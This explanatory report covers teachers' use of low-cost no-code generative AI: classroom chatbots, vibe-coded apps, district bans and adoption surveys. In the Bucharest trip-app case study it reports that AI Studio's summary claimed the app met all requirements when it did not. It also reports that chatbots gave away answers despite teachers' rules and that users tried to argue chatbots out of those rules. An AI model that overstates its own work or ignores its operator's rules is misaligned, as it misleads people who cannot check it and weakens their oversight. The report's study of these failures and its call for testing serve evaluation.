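# Teachers' use of low-cost, no-code generative AI: why it spread quickly, what it risks and how institutions respond

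## What no-code generative AI tools are and how schools first met them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a written request. A no-code tool lets a person set up software by typing plain language or filling in a form, without programming. Since late 2022, products that combine the two have been available, often for free, in an ordinary web browser. Teachers use them to write lesson plans, quizzes, feedback on essays and letters home and, more recently, to build chatbots and small apps for their classes. A teacher with an idea on Sunday evening can have something to show students on Monday without asking the school to buy anything. This convenience accounts for much of the appeal, but skipping the purchase also causes much of the trouble, because someone usually checks a product when a school buys it.

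### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly all of these tools run on a large language model (or simply a "model"), the AI system that generates the text. The company that sells the classroom tool usually rents its model from a larger firm. Developers train a model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting it when the prediction is wrong. In use, the finished model still predicts what comes next, computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) based on the text it is given. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

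The draw explains why the same request can give different answers. Suppose a science teacher asks for a worksheet on the water cycle, and the text so far reads "Water rises into the air by". The model might give "evaporation" a probability of 70 percent and split the rest among other words. If the teacher makes the request ten times, about three of the worksheets will continue the sentence with a different word. Because every later word depends on the earlier ones, two worksheets from the same request can differ considerably. Developers can set the software to take the most probable token every time, but answers from commercial services can still vary, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

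Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The training text isn't labeled as true or false, and a fluent falsehood can be quite probable. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to the way developers train and test models, which resembles a school exam with no penalty for guessing. The news site ForkLog quotes the researchers' example of a model that has to give a stranger's birthday. A guess earns a point one time in 365, while "I don't know" never does, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher. If a wrong answer lost a full point, a guess would score almost −1 on average, and "I don't know" would score higher, at zero. Vempala (2025), a co-author of the paper, proposed roughly this kind of marking in a talk with the same title.

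Newer models hallucinate less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported a significant drop with GPT-5, though the problem remained. The remaining errors are hard for teachers to spot because a wrong sentence in a handout reads just like the right ones.

A prompt is the text a user types. Classroom products commonly put a system prompt in front of it, which is a set of standing instructions that define the model's role and rules. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a product and watched 27 middle school teachers use it. Their software sends the model the teacher's instructions, then the conversation so far, then the student's latest question. If a student types "What is 3/4 + 1/8?" into a chatbot without such instructions, it will probably answer 7/8. If the system prompt says "give hints, never the answer", the chatbot is more likely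 to ask about common denominators. But the instructions only change how likely each reply is and don't control the model as strictly as program code controls a computer, so the chatbot will sometimes give the answer anyway.

### Four kinds of tool

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, takes requests on any subject. *Beyond ChatGPT* (Langreo, 2023), an article in Education Week, reports that by August 2023 Google and Microsoft offered free competitors to ChatGPT, and teachers were using all of these chatbots to write lesson plans and emails. Some teachers also used chatbots in their lessons. *How Teachers and Students Think about and Use A.I* (Singer, 2023) describes Jennifer Parnell, a history teacher at a New Jersey independent school, who had ChatGPT produce an essay for a final exam and asked her students to find the errors in it and rewrite it.

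An AI teacher assistant uses the same sort of model but offers a menu of school tasks. The teacher typically fills in a grade level and a topic, and the company has already written the rest of the prompt. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, lists lesson planning, grading, communication and administrative work as typical uses. A teacher might upload a lesson that already works and ask for versions of its assignment for students at different levels. Langreo found that the early products, among them Education Copilot and Eduaide.AI, did little that ChatGPT could not do, and many charged for it, so educators tended to stay with ChatGPT. Meanwhile, companies already established in schools were adding similar functions to their software. Edpuzzle, which teachers use to cut videos and attach questions to them, began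 to write the questions and grade the answers.

To make a teacher-configured chatbot, a teacher writes a system prompt, or fills in a form that becomes one, and usually gives the chatbot to students. One teacher in Riahi and colleagues' workshops described a "playful, kid-friendly" fractions tutor that would give hints, correct misconceptions and use visuals. The prompt can be short. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 217 chatbots that 85 college educators had made on Playlab, a nonprofit no-code platform. The median system prompt was 296 words long, about a page of double-spaced text.

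The newest kind is an app that a model codes from a teacher's description. The teacher tries the result and asks for changes, a process programmers call vibe coding. Lin and Zou (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding*, gave 15 trainee and 13 practising teachers, none with a programming background, half an hour to build whatever they liked. The practising teachers mostly automated things they already did, such as a weekly reading check that marks itself. The trainees leaned more towards games and reading aids. Both groups had firm views on teaching quality but tested the software lightly. One teacher rejected red feedback for young children because it looked too much like an error mark. One trainee checked only that the first question led to the next and did not try all the wrong answers.

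Longer projects are possible too. *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2026) follows three teachers from rural East Tennessee who spent eight weeks working with four university mentors on a story-based game for middle school mathematics. None of the teachers taught mathematics. They used Google's AI Studio, which is free for educators and needs no installation.

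Checking an app is a different problem from checking a chatbot. A chatbot generates each reply anew, so one good answer is little guarantee that later ones will be good. An app runs the same code for everyone, so if it marks a question wrongly, it does so for the whole class. Some apps also call a model while they run, and these have both problems.

### Teacher-facing and student-facing use

A tool is teacher-facing when only the teacher uses it, and student-facing (or "learner-facing" in English official texts) when students use it themselves. The label describes the use more than the product. ChatGPT, for example, is teacher-facing when a teacher drafts a quiz with it but becomes student-facing when a class types questions into it. Teachers build tools for both uses. Of the chatbots that Liu and colleagues collected, 59 percent were for students and 35 percent for educators or other staff.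 Those figures come from one platform and one training programme for college educators, in which building a chatbot was required, so they give only a rough idea of what schoolteachers make.

Most later rules treat teacher-facing and student-facing tools differently. One example is New York City's September 2026 ban on student-facing AI up to eighth grade, reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The argument for the distinction is that an adult using a teacher-facing tool can discard a bad answer before a child sees it, while a child using a student-facing tool reads the answer first.

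The more carefully teachers read what these tools generate, the better they can protect students from its flaws. Common Sense Media calls teacher assistants "invisible influencers" because students see the discussion questions, lesson texts and feedback they generate. In its tests, the tools sometimes presented one side of an issue as fact. The organization worries most about new teachers, who may be comfortable with the technology but lack the experience to spot a poor lesson. Schools would therefore be wrong to take "teacher-facing", which describes who operates the tool, to mean that students are not affected.

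Apps don't fit neatly into the distinction between teacher-facing and student-facing AI. Students use a vibe-coded reading check directly, but it may not run a model while they use it, because the teacher used the model earlier to write the code. A rule against students using generative AI might therefore not cover the app, even though only its maker has looked at it.

### What changed from older classroom software

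Companies used to build classroom software, administrators bought it, and teachers adapted it as best they could, according to Torrey Trust, a professor of learning technology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in Klein (2026), *A District Expects to Save $200K From AI-Powered 'Vibe Coding.' Here's How*. She says most of the developers are not educators and their products often fail to match what classrooms need. District rules assumed this process. Under Los Angeles Unified School District's *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023), students promise to use only software and hardware that the district has authorized.

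Buying software had its faults as a process, but it gave a district an occasion to ask where student data would go and who would fix the product when it broke. When a teacher makes a tool for free, nothing prompts the district to ask. *Vibe Coding in K–12*, from CoSN, the US association of school technology leaders, describes a teacher who built practical classroom tools with ChatGPT and began sharing them with colleagues. The tools met real needs, but a district technology leader stepped in because they had skipped the review that other classroom technology goes through, and the code might have exposed student information without the teacher noticing. CoSN calls this general pattern "shadow software development". It advises letting teachers experiment freely with invented data and requiring a review once real students or real records are involved. That is a sensible rule, though it relies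 on teachers telling the district what they have built.

### The bans of 2022–23 and their reversal

Districts had first faced the problem in a simpler form when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. No district had bought it, so none could cancel the purchase, but districts could block the website on their own networks and devices.

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest US school district, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. A spokesperson said the aim was to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. New York City, the largest district, imposed its block the same month after schools asked for it, its education department's spokeswoman told the trade publication Government Technology. The department confirmed the block on January 3, 2023. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department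 blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the department's reasons were harm to student learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content.

Other districts followed. According to Brookings' *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?*, Fairfax County in Virginia cited the federal law on protecting children online, Austin cited academic integrity and child safety, and Seattle blocked six other AI writing sites along with ChatGPT. Chicago and Philadelphia left access open.

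"Ban" overstates most of these restrictions. Students in New York could still open ChatGPT on a phone or home computer, and individual schools could apply for access. The department put ChatGPT in the same class of restricted sites as YouTube and Netflix. Its block also applied to teachers using school computers, whereas Baltimore County blocked ChatGPT on student devices and browsers.

Some districts lifted their restrictions within months. New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, did so in May 2023. In his essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that the "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers, and he pointed to a Queens middle school where teachers were already trying it for lesson plans and grading. That October the district announced an AI Policy Lab to work out its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). Walla Walla,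 a Washington state district of about 5,500 students, blocked ChatGPT for students in February 2023 and unblocked it in July.

Los Angeles's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, had a different worry. He told the New York Times in August 2023 that children with their own devices and open connections at home were already benefiting, while those who depended on district equipment were not. PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT's Place in the Classroom* carried his remarks and noted that Milwaukee was keeping its block. His objection is a good one against any block that covers only the school's network, since such a block falls hardest on the students with the least access elsewhere. But in the summer of 2023 there was little evidence on whether access was helping the other children.

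In October 2023 the district added AI to its general rules for computer use. Children under 13 had to agree not to use AI tools. Students also had to keep personal information out of their prompts and cite AI when they used it. Students aged 13 and over could use the tools under school supervision after completing a lesson on "digital citizenship", according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

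## How a teacher builds a chatbot without writing code

In 2023 districts were reacting to chatbots that companies had designed, but by 2026 teachers could design their own in about an hour. The platform that Riahi and colleagues built for their teacher workshops is a good example to follow step by step because their paper describes what the software does with everything a teacher enters.

### From a form to a system prompt

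The teacher starts by filling in a form with two main free-text fields. "Purpose" is for the chatbot's goal, role and subject, and "Rules" is for how it should teach and what it should refuse to do. Other fields cover its persona, meaning its character and tone of voice.

Below these are four sliders for confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness, each with a low, medium and high setting. Because a model works on text, the software looks up each setting in a table and retrieves a sentence that an administrator wrote in advance. For instance, low formality might become "Use everyday language". The teacher also picks one of six models, which range from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 down to a small version of Llama, and can switch between them without changing the instructions.

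When a student sends a message, the software combines all this into one long text for the model. Suppose a teacher has entered "Help seventh graders plan an experiment on plant growth" as the purpose and "Ask one question at a time. Do not write the hypothesis for the student" as the rules, and a student types "whats a good hypothesis". The text starts with the purpose and the rules, each under its own label and exactly as the teacher typed it. The slider sentences come next, then any earlier conversation, and finally the student's question. The model generates a reply to the whole text, and nobody has had to program anything.

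Before sharing the chatbot, the teacher can play the student in a test window. One button sends a reply to a second model for a fact check, and another shows two models' replies side by side.

The form isn't entirely self-explanatory. One teacher said of the sliders, "I didn't understand what they were supposed to do." The workshops concentrated on Purpose and Rules, and the researchers left the sliders out of their analysis, so the study doesn't show whether the sliders make a useful difference. The Purpose field's length limit annoyed some teachers, though one found that it forced them to be more specific.

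### How the chatbot uses uploaded files

A teacher can also upload class materials, such as a handout. For each question, the platform finds the closest passages in the file and sends only those to the model along with the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

The software first cuts the document into chunks of 1,000 characters, roughly 160 words of English. Each chunk repeats the last 200 characters of the one before, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. A new chunk therefore starts every 800 characters. The number of chunks is the document's length minus 200, divided by 800 and rounded up, which gives 13 for a 10,000-character handout. The first chunk covers characters 1 to 1,000, the second covers 801 to 1,800, and the last, which is shorter, covers 9,601 to 10,000.

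A small language model then turns each chunk into a vector, in this case a list of 384 numbers. The model is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. When a student asks why puddles disappear, the software converts the question the same way and finds the chunks with the closest lists. The paragraph on evaporation should rank near the top even if it never mentions puddles.

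This search works best when the answer is in one place, and badly for a request like "summarize the handout", because no chunk resembles that request much more than the others do. If the handout doesn't cover a question, the search may still return the nearest chunk, however irrelevant, and the model may then answer from its training. The search also runs only when someone has switched it on, so a teacher who has uploaded a handout could easily assume that the chatbot is using it when it isn't.

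### What teachers choose to set

Instructors most wanted to control course material in *Bespoke Bots* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small interview study. The researchers sorted 182 classroom prompts and product features into ten kinds of customization, then asked ten university instructors in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to rank them, with room for only three in the top group. Six instructors put course material in the top group, and the other four gave it middle priority. One of the instructors, who also develops his university's chatbot, described a physics instructor who was "miffed" that the chatbot used a different symbol from the one in his course.

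Six instructors also gave top priority to teaching strategy, such as offering hints or worked examples, although three ranked it low. Seven ranked guardrails (limits on what the chatbot may do) in the middle, mostly because they expected safety to be built in. Hardly anyone cared about persona, and one instructor objected to it because he feared that students would form relationships with an AI instead of with people. The instructors disagreed about whether the chatbot should adapt to individual students. The coordinator of a calculus course with 4,000 students wanted adaptation to keep them engaged, while an instructor thinking of a class of 600 said that students sometimes need to struggle with the same difficulty.

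The middle school teachers in the workshops filled in their forms in a similar way. In the Rules field, 24 of the 27 wrote about teaching strategy, 21 wrote about course material, and 14 set limits, such as not giving direct answers. But 24 also gave their chatbot a persona, usually an encouraging one, though one configuration specified the Pharaoh of Ancient Egypt. This contrast with the university instructors probably doesn't mean much, because the form had fields for persona and people tend to fill in the fields they are given.

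*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a template steers what people write. It examines 214 chatbots that 87 college educators made on Playlab, in what looks like the same training course as the *EduWild* collection. The platform offered a starter template with lines such as "You are an expert in ___". Close to 90 percent of the chatbots had a role, a context and a sequence of steps, all of which the template included. The course also taught educators to include worked examples for the model to imitate, but the template had no place for them, and only 31 percent of the chatbots had any. In 27 cases, the educator left the template unchanged.

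The educators were also better at specifying what a chatbot should do than what it shouldn't. All 187 chatbots with instructions of their own were given a task, such as tutoring or giving feedback. A third were told to withhold direct answers, about a tenth had instructions for dealing with false information, and fewer than 2 percent had instructions that mentioned confidentiality.

### How closely the chatbots followed their instructions

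Riahi and colleagues held their workshops in two US states in summer 2026. The teachers, most of whom taught science, watched a 20-minute introduction, spent about an hour building and testing, and then discussed the results in focus groups. The researchers matched each chatbot reply in the logs with the message before it and with the teacher's settings. That gave them about 290 exchanges, or roughly 11 per chatbot.

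The researchers had the model GPT-5.6 Sol score every exchange from 1 to 4 on four criteria, using sample exchanges that two of them had scored by hand. They then combined the scores for each chatbot and counted a 3 or 4 as a pass.

| Criterion | What the reply had to match | Chatbots that passed, of 27 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The user's message | 24 (88.9%) | 3.67 |
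| Persona | The character and tone the teacher chose | 22 (81.5%) | 3.48 |
| Rules | The teacher's rules | 19 (70.4%) | 3.26 |
| Purpose | The teacher's stated goal | 16 (59.3%) | 3.00 |

The chatbots were better at answering questions in the right voice than at doing what the teachers intended. Two teachers asked for open-ended, step-by-step reasoning but found that the replies lacked it. Another gave two models the same instruction not to reveal the answer, and "one model gave the answer and the other didn't".

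The rules figure probably overstates how well the chatbots follow their rules. A score of 3 means a reply follows most of the rules, so a reply could follow four out of five, break "do not give the answer" and still pass. The purpose figure may understate how well the chatbots serve their purpose. A purpose such as planning a whole experiment takes many exchanges, and a good reply to one small question will cover only part of it. Riahi and colleagues suggest something similar.

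The researchers also used one model to grade others, and its scores matched their own 77 percent of the time on a sample of 58 exchanges. Agreement rose to 83 percent after they improved the scoring instructions, but they tested these on the same 58 exchanges, so agreement on new ones could be lower. The sample of 27 chatbots is also small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the purpose result runs from about 41 to 75 percent. The finding that a fluent chatbot can fail to serve its teacher's purpose still seems solid, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

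### Why a written rule does not bind a model

A program written to hide a quiz answer until the third attempt will do so whatever the student types. A system prompt with the same instruction only makes the chatbot less likely to reveal the answer early, and the student's message can make it more likely, because the model processes both as part of the same text. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, but they also train them to be helpful, and a plain request for an answer is a strong cue to provide one.

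A chatbot may give students direct answers even when their teacher has written a rule against it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, followed 16 teachers in Washington state and the 878 students who used the chatbots they had configured. Two of the six authors work for Colleague AI, the company behind the tool. The rate at which the chatbot gave a final answer was 7.7 percent where the teacher had written such a rule and 16.2 percent elsewhere. The tool's built-in instructions also discouraged direct answers, so the 7.7 percent occurred despite two layers of instruction. The rate was 26.1 percent when students asked outright for the answer and 12.5 percent when they didn't.

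The teachers decided whether to write the rule, so other differences between their classes may explain part of the gap. The chatbot typically gave an answer after a long run of hints, as a human tutor might have done, so some of these answers were not failures of teaching.

As a conversation grows, a model can break a rule that it still remembers. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models given brainstorming tasks could recall their constraints after each of five turns. But when prompts put pressure on the models, Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, failed to meet a constraint it could recall in 42 percent of runs at the first turn and 79 percent at the second. For GPT-5.4, the figure never rose above about 21 percent. This fits what the workshop teacher saw when two models treated the same rule differently, and it suggests that the choice of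 model can matter as much as the wording of the rule.

Telling a chatbot more firmly to follow its instructions may not help much. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested a system prompt that told models to follow instructions better and found no improvement. Some persona prompts lowered reliability by up to 8.2 percent, though the effect depended on the model. This gives teachers a small reason for caution about personas such as the Pharaoh.

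Still, a system prompt is usually worth writing. In the long conversations tested in *One Battle After Another* (2025), the more capable models followed instructions better when a system prompt explained the task. Removing the prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro the most and slightly helped Llama 4. But students can always open a standard chatbot in another tab, however good the instructions are.

### What an hour of testing can and cannot show

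An hour is enough to find obvious mistakes. One workshop group asked its water-cycle chatbot one question about the water cycle and one about something else. The chatbot answered the first and declined the second. Two messages like these show that the model has received the instruction and can follow it, but it is harder to find out how often it will do so.

Suppose a chatbot gives the answer away in 7.7 percent of conversations. A teacher who tries three conversations, the median among the educators in the study by Xiao and colleagues, has a 79 percent chance (0.923³) of not seeing this happen. If 30 students then hold one conversation each, the chance that at least one of them is given the answer is about 91 percent (1 − 0.923³⁰).

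This calculation assumes that teachers test a chatbot the way students use it, but they mostly don't, because a teacher playing the student naturally cooperates. Of the 214 chatbots, 36 reached real users, and the researchers compared those users' conversations with the builders' own tests. The builders had tried 91 percent of the ordinary uses but only 6 of the 23 kinds of misuse, counted separately for each chatbot. The misuse included seeking answers, having the chatbot ghostwrite work and trying to talk it out of its rules.

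Giving away answers accounted for 38 percent of the failures with real users and 4 percent of those in the builders' tests. In 92 percent of these cases, the chatbot already had a rule against direct answers. The rule may still help, because educators probably write it where they most expect students to want answers. The Washington comparison is a better guide to its effect. But builders who write the rule still need to test it by trying to make the chatbot break it.

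The chatbots that were tested more didn't have fewer failures. The study covered only 36 chatbots, so it could easily have missed a benefit, but Xiao and colleagues plausibly suggest that the builders kept testing the wrong things. The researchers recommend at least one test conversation for each kind of misuse that real users have attempted. For a teacher with an hour, ten minutes of these tests looks more useful than another round of polite questions. All the users in the study were adults, so a list of misuses for schools would need to draw on what children try.

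Software can also require teachers to test a chatbot before publishing it. *PromptDecipher* (Koyama, Xiao and Stamper, 2026) started from 121 instructor-made chatbots, almost none of which had been systematically tested before publication. The tool lets teachers correct a bad reply directly, as they would a student's work. A model then infers what the teacher wanted, proposes a change to the system prompt and reruns the earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. Teachers must complete at least one such round before they can publish the chatbot. The idea is sensible, but the researchers had yet to report whether it produces better chatbots. Their examples of simulated students include one who follows the expected path, one who struggles and one who goes off topic, and it would be useful to add one who just wants the answer.

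### Apps that a model programs from a description

A chatbot form shows the teacher every instruction they have written. With a vibe-coded app, the model writes the code for the screens, calculations and storage, and the teacher usually sees only the running app in a preview window. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) notes that apps with a visible interface suit vibe coding because users can often judge a feature by looking at it, even if it would take a person a long time to program. Teachers can't check the parts of an app that don't appear on screen this way.

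*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no programming background, wanted an app to manage school trips. She wrote a long description of it in Romanian, and her co-author, a computer scientist who had built her earlier apps, added four technical requirements. AI Studio produced the app in about seven minutes and publishing it took another three, but the two of them spent more than 24 hours testing it.

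Much of the app worked. It wouldn't enrol a child twice in the same class, and it let only members of a class join that class's trip. It came with plausible Romanian names and schools as sample data. Other faults were harder to find. The calendar blocked birth dates before the permitted year, but the app accepted the same dates when the teacher typed them in. She could also move a trip to the year 1 CE. In a table of trip totals, the headings were one column too far to the left, so the figures appeared under the wrong labels.

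The pair had also asked for a Microsoft Access database. They got a web page made to look like Access. The app and its data were in the cloud, and they could not download and install it. AI Studio's summary nevertheless described the app as meeting all the requirements, and a teacher without a computer scientist's help might well have believed it. Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can now make software this way, but one determined teacher with expert help is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

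It is especially hard to tell from the screen where a tool stores its data. A reading check might save scores in the browser of one laptop, so they are missing when the student uses another. Or it might save them in an online database, and then someone has to decide who can read them, which is a privacy question. The two versions can look identical in the preview. A self-marking quiz may also hold the correct answers in code that the browser downloads, where a student can find them.

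Logins have the same problem. A convincing sign-in page may sit in front of a database that will return any student's record to anyone who knows how to query it. To check, the teacher would have to sign in as one invented student and try to reach another's results, and most people wouldn't think to do that. The app may also need updates later if it depends on a hosting service, on code that other people maintain or on a model that a company can withdraw. If it stops working during the school year, the teacher has to ask a model to repair code they have never read, and then check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

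Teachers may not need to learn to read code. Some of the teachers whom Lin and Zou observed tried to follow the code and found it overwhelming, but the ten expert developers in the study didn't read it line by line either. They divided an app into parts, tested each part separately and had a model write test cases for the common paths through the app. Some decided in advance what would count as success at each stage. One expert still complained that AI-written code looks so clean that errors are harder to notice. The experts had clear requirements and used tools they already knew, so the comparison slightly favors them.

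Several teachers dealt with the uncertainty by attempting less. One gave up on an AI tutor for every student, admitting to having no idea how to build or test one, and made a multi-part course instead. Another moved an app from lesson time to after school because young children would lose patience if it lagged. These seem like good decisions, and neither required programming knowledge.

Expert help can take a project further, but it requires a lot of staff. In the game-building workshop that Song and colleagues ran, the four university mentors made 60 percent of the recorded contributions, chiefly by explaining things, demonstrating the software and making suggestions. This count understates the teachers' share of the work because it covers only the live sessions, and the teachers did much of their building between sessions. Still, few schools could offer a teacher more than one mentor for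 a single game.

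## How fast teachers took up the tools, and why

Few teachers will ever build a chatbot or an app, but far more ask an existing chatbot for a quiz or a worksheet. In the United States, the share of teachers using AI stayed between about a fifth and a third until spring 2024. It roughly doubled over the next year or so and has changed little since.

### The US figures from 2023 to 2026

In fall 2023, 18 percent of US schoolteachers were using AI for teaching and another 15 percent had tried it at least once. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures from a survey of 1,020 teachers by RAND, a nonprofit research institution that keeps nationally representative panels of educators. In spring 2024, RAND surveyed 9,126 teachers of English, mathematics or science. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among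 U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) reports that a quarter of them had used AI to plan or teach that school year, and another 15 percent had used it only outside their job. The two surveys covered different groups of teachers, so the seven-point difference may not reflect growth.

A year later, in spring 2025, 53 percent of teachers of the same three subjects used AI for planning or teaching, up more than 25 points, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). The EdWeek Research Center found a similar pattern, with 34 percent of teachers using AI in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, according to Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (2026). These figures include everyone who used AI "a little", "some" or "a lot".

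Growth then seems to have stopped. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that use had held steady over the past year. Gallup found that six in ten teachers used AI for work in 2024–25 (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). In October, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put the share who had used it the year before at 59 percent.

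While Gallup found a flat share of users, HMH's *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past* reports that use climbed from 67 percent in 2025 to 80 percent in 2026. Gallup's figures probably deserve more weight. HMH is a publisher that also sells an AI tool for writing feedback, and it surveyed 1,200 "educators", a looser group than teachers. For its early 2026 study, Gallup recruited 2,069 public school teachers from a panel built by random sampling, according to Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. Even with a flat share of users, overall use could have grown if the same teachers were using AI more often.

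### Why the surveys disagree

Published estimates of teachers' AI use in the 2024–25 school year range from RAND's 53 percent to 85 percent from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit. The higher figure appears in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Later surveys also produced high figures. Kelly's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* describes a poll by TPT, a marketplace where teachers sell each other lesson materials, and Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by IBM. For England, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* uses data from Teacher Tapp, an app that sends more than 10,000 teachers three questions a day.

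| Source and survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route Fifty on RAND, spring 2025 | US teachers of English, mathematics and science | Use for planning or teaching | 53% |
| Ash on Gallup, 2024–25 | US teachers | Any use for work | 60% (32% at least weekly) |
| GovTech on the Center for Democracy and Technology, 2024–25 | US teachers | Any use during the school year | 85% |
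| Kelly on TPT, 2026 | 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff worldwide | Any use, even once | 80% (58% regularly or occasionally) |
| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 1,019 US educators, of whom 626 were classroom teachers | Any experience with AI tools | 84% |
| Wespieser on Teacher Tapp, late 2025 | Roughly 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in England | Any use for schoolwork, ever | 88% |

Much of the difference between the surveys comes from how they define "use." In TPT's poll, 22 percent of respondents had tried AI only once or twice. Excluding them leaves 58 percent who had used it more often, close to Gallup's 60 and EdWeek's 61. For 2023, RAND's 18 percent included only regular users, as Education Week (2024) notes. Adding the 15 percent who had only tried AI gives 33 percent, close to EdWeek's 34.

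The figures are much lower when use is defined more strictly. In Gallup's survey, only about a third of US teachers used AI weekly. In England, 88 percent of teachers had used it at some point, but when Teacher Tapp asked about their most recent lesson, 14 percent said they had planned it with AI, and nearly all of those had used AI for only part of the planning.

The surveys also differ in which tools they count. In 2024 RAND told teachers that AI included chatbots, adaptive learning systems such as Khan Academy and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Some of the early "AI users" may never have used generative AI, in which case generative AI use grew faster than RAND's series suggests. Teachers don't apply such definitions consistently either. In the same survey, 4 percent of teachers said they used AI at least weekly to plan lessons, while 5 to 7 percent, depending on the subject,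 said they used ChatGPT at least weekly for instruction. The questions were slightly different, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

Including administrators in a survey raises its figure for AI use, because 58 percent of principals used AI in their jobs in 2023–24, more than twice the share of teachers. Administrators and support staff made up 19 percent of TPT's respondents, and nearly two-fifths of Morning Consult's educators were not classroom teachers. People who choose to answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it. Rakisheva, Lindgren and Verschueren's *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?* found that 68 percent of nearly 900 Illinois teachers had used AI in the past year, but it didn't weight the answers to match the state's teachers.

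None of this fully explains the 85 percent. If the survey question also counted private use, that could explain much of the difference from Gallup's 60 percent for the same year, since many teachers in RAND's survey had used AI only outside work, but this is a guess. The best estimate for US teachers is that about six in ten use AI for their work and three in ten use it every week.

England may be ahead. By autumn 2025 a majority of teachers there used AI weekly, according to Teacher Tapp, which weights its answers to match the national workforce. The trend across the UK is less clear. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports an August 2026 YouGov survey in which about four in five UK teachers used AI at work, roughly double the share a year earlier, which implies about 40 percent in 2025. But Poet and Aston's *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can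 save time* cites a Teacher Tapp figure of 57 percent for August 2024, so the two pollsters must be measuring different things.

### Differences by grade, subject and school poverty

Teachers of older students use AI more. In RAND's 2023–24 survey, 34 percent of teachers in grades 6 to 12 used it, compared with 18 percent of elementary teachers. By spring 2025, the shares were 69 percent in high school, 64 percent in middle school, 42 percent in elementary school and 29 percent in public preschools (Coffey, 2026, *1 in 3 Pre-K Teachers Uses Generative AI at School*). Use among elementary teachers had more than doubled. Preschool teachers worried that more screen time would take away from the human contact that young children need.

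Subject mattered about as much as grade. In 2023–24, 39 percent of English teachers and 37 percent of science teachers used AI, but only 21 percent of mathematics teachers did. This may be partly because models are particularly useful for rewriting texts. Of the roughly 200 teachers who told RAND that they used AI to adapt work for different students, typically by changing the reading level of a passage, only about ten taught mathematics. Wespieser suggests that mathematics teachers in England use AI less because they already have specialist software and because models calculate unreliably. The second reason is much weaker now that models have improved.

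Teachers in poorer schools were less likely to use AI but used it more often when they did. In 2023–24, 30 percent of teachers used it in schools where fewer than a quarter of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 23 percent in schools where at least three-quarters qualified. But among teachers who planned lessons with AI, 25 percent in the poorest schools did so weekly, compared with 16 percent in the richest. If the same share of AI users planned lessons with it in both groups, the overall rates of weekly planning with AI would be similar, at about 5 percent of all teachers in the poorest schools and 4 percent in the richest.

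Kaufman and colleagues suggest that teachers in poorer schools face more obstacles at first, such as a lack of technology, but then find that AI meets a real need. Something similar happened between 2015 and 2017, when use of Teachers Pay Teachers (TPT's former name) and similar sites rose particularly among teachers with many low-income students, English learners or students with disabilities. RAND's researchers thought these teachers lacked the materials and guidance to adapt lessons. AI use could follow the same path, although training may favor richer districts. RAND projected that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers on AI by fall 2025, compared with six in ten high-poverty districts (Education Week, 2025).

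### What teachers ask the tools to do

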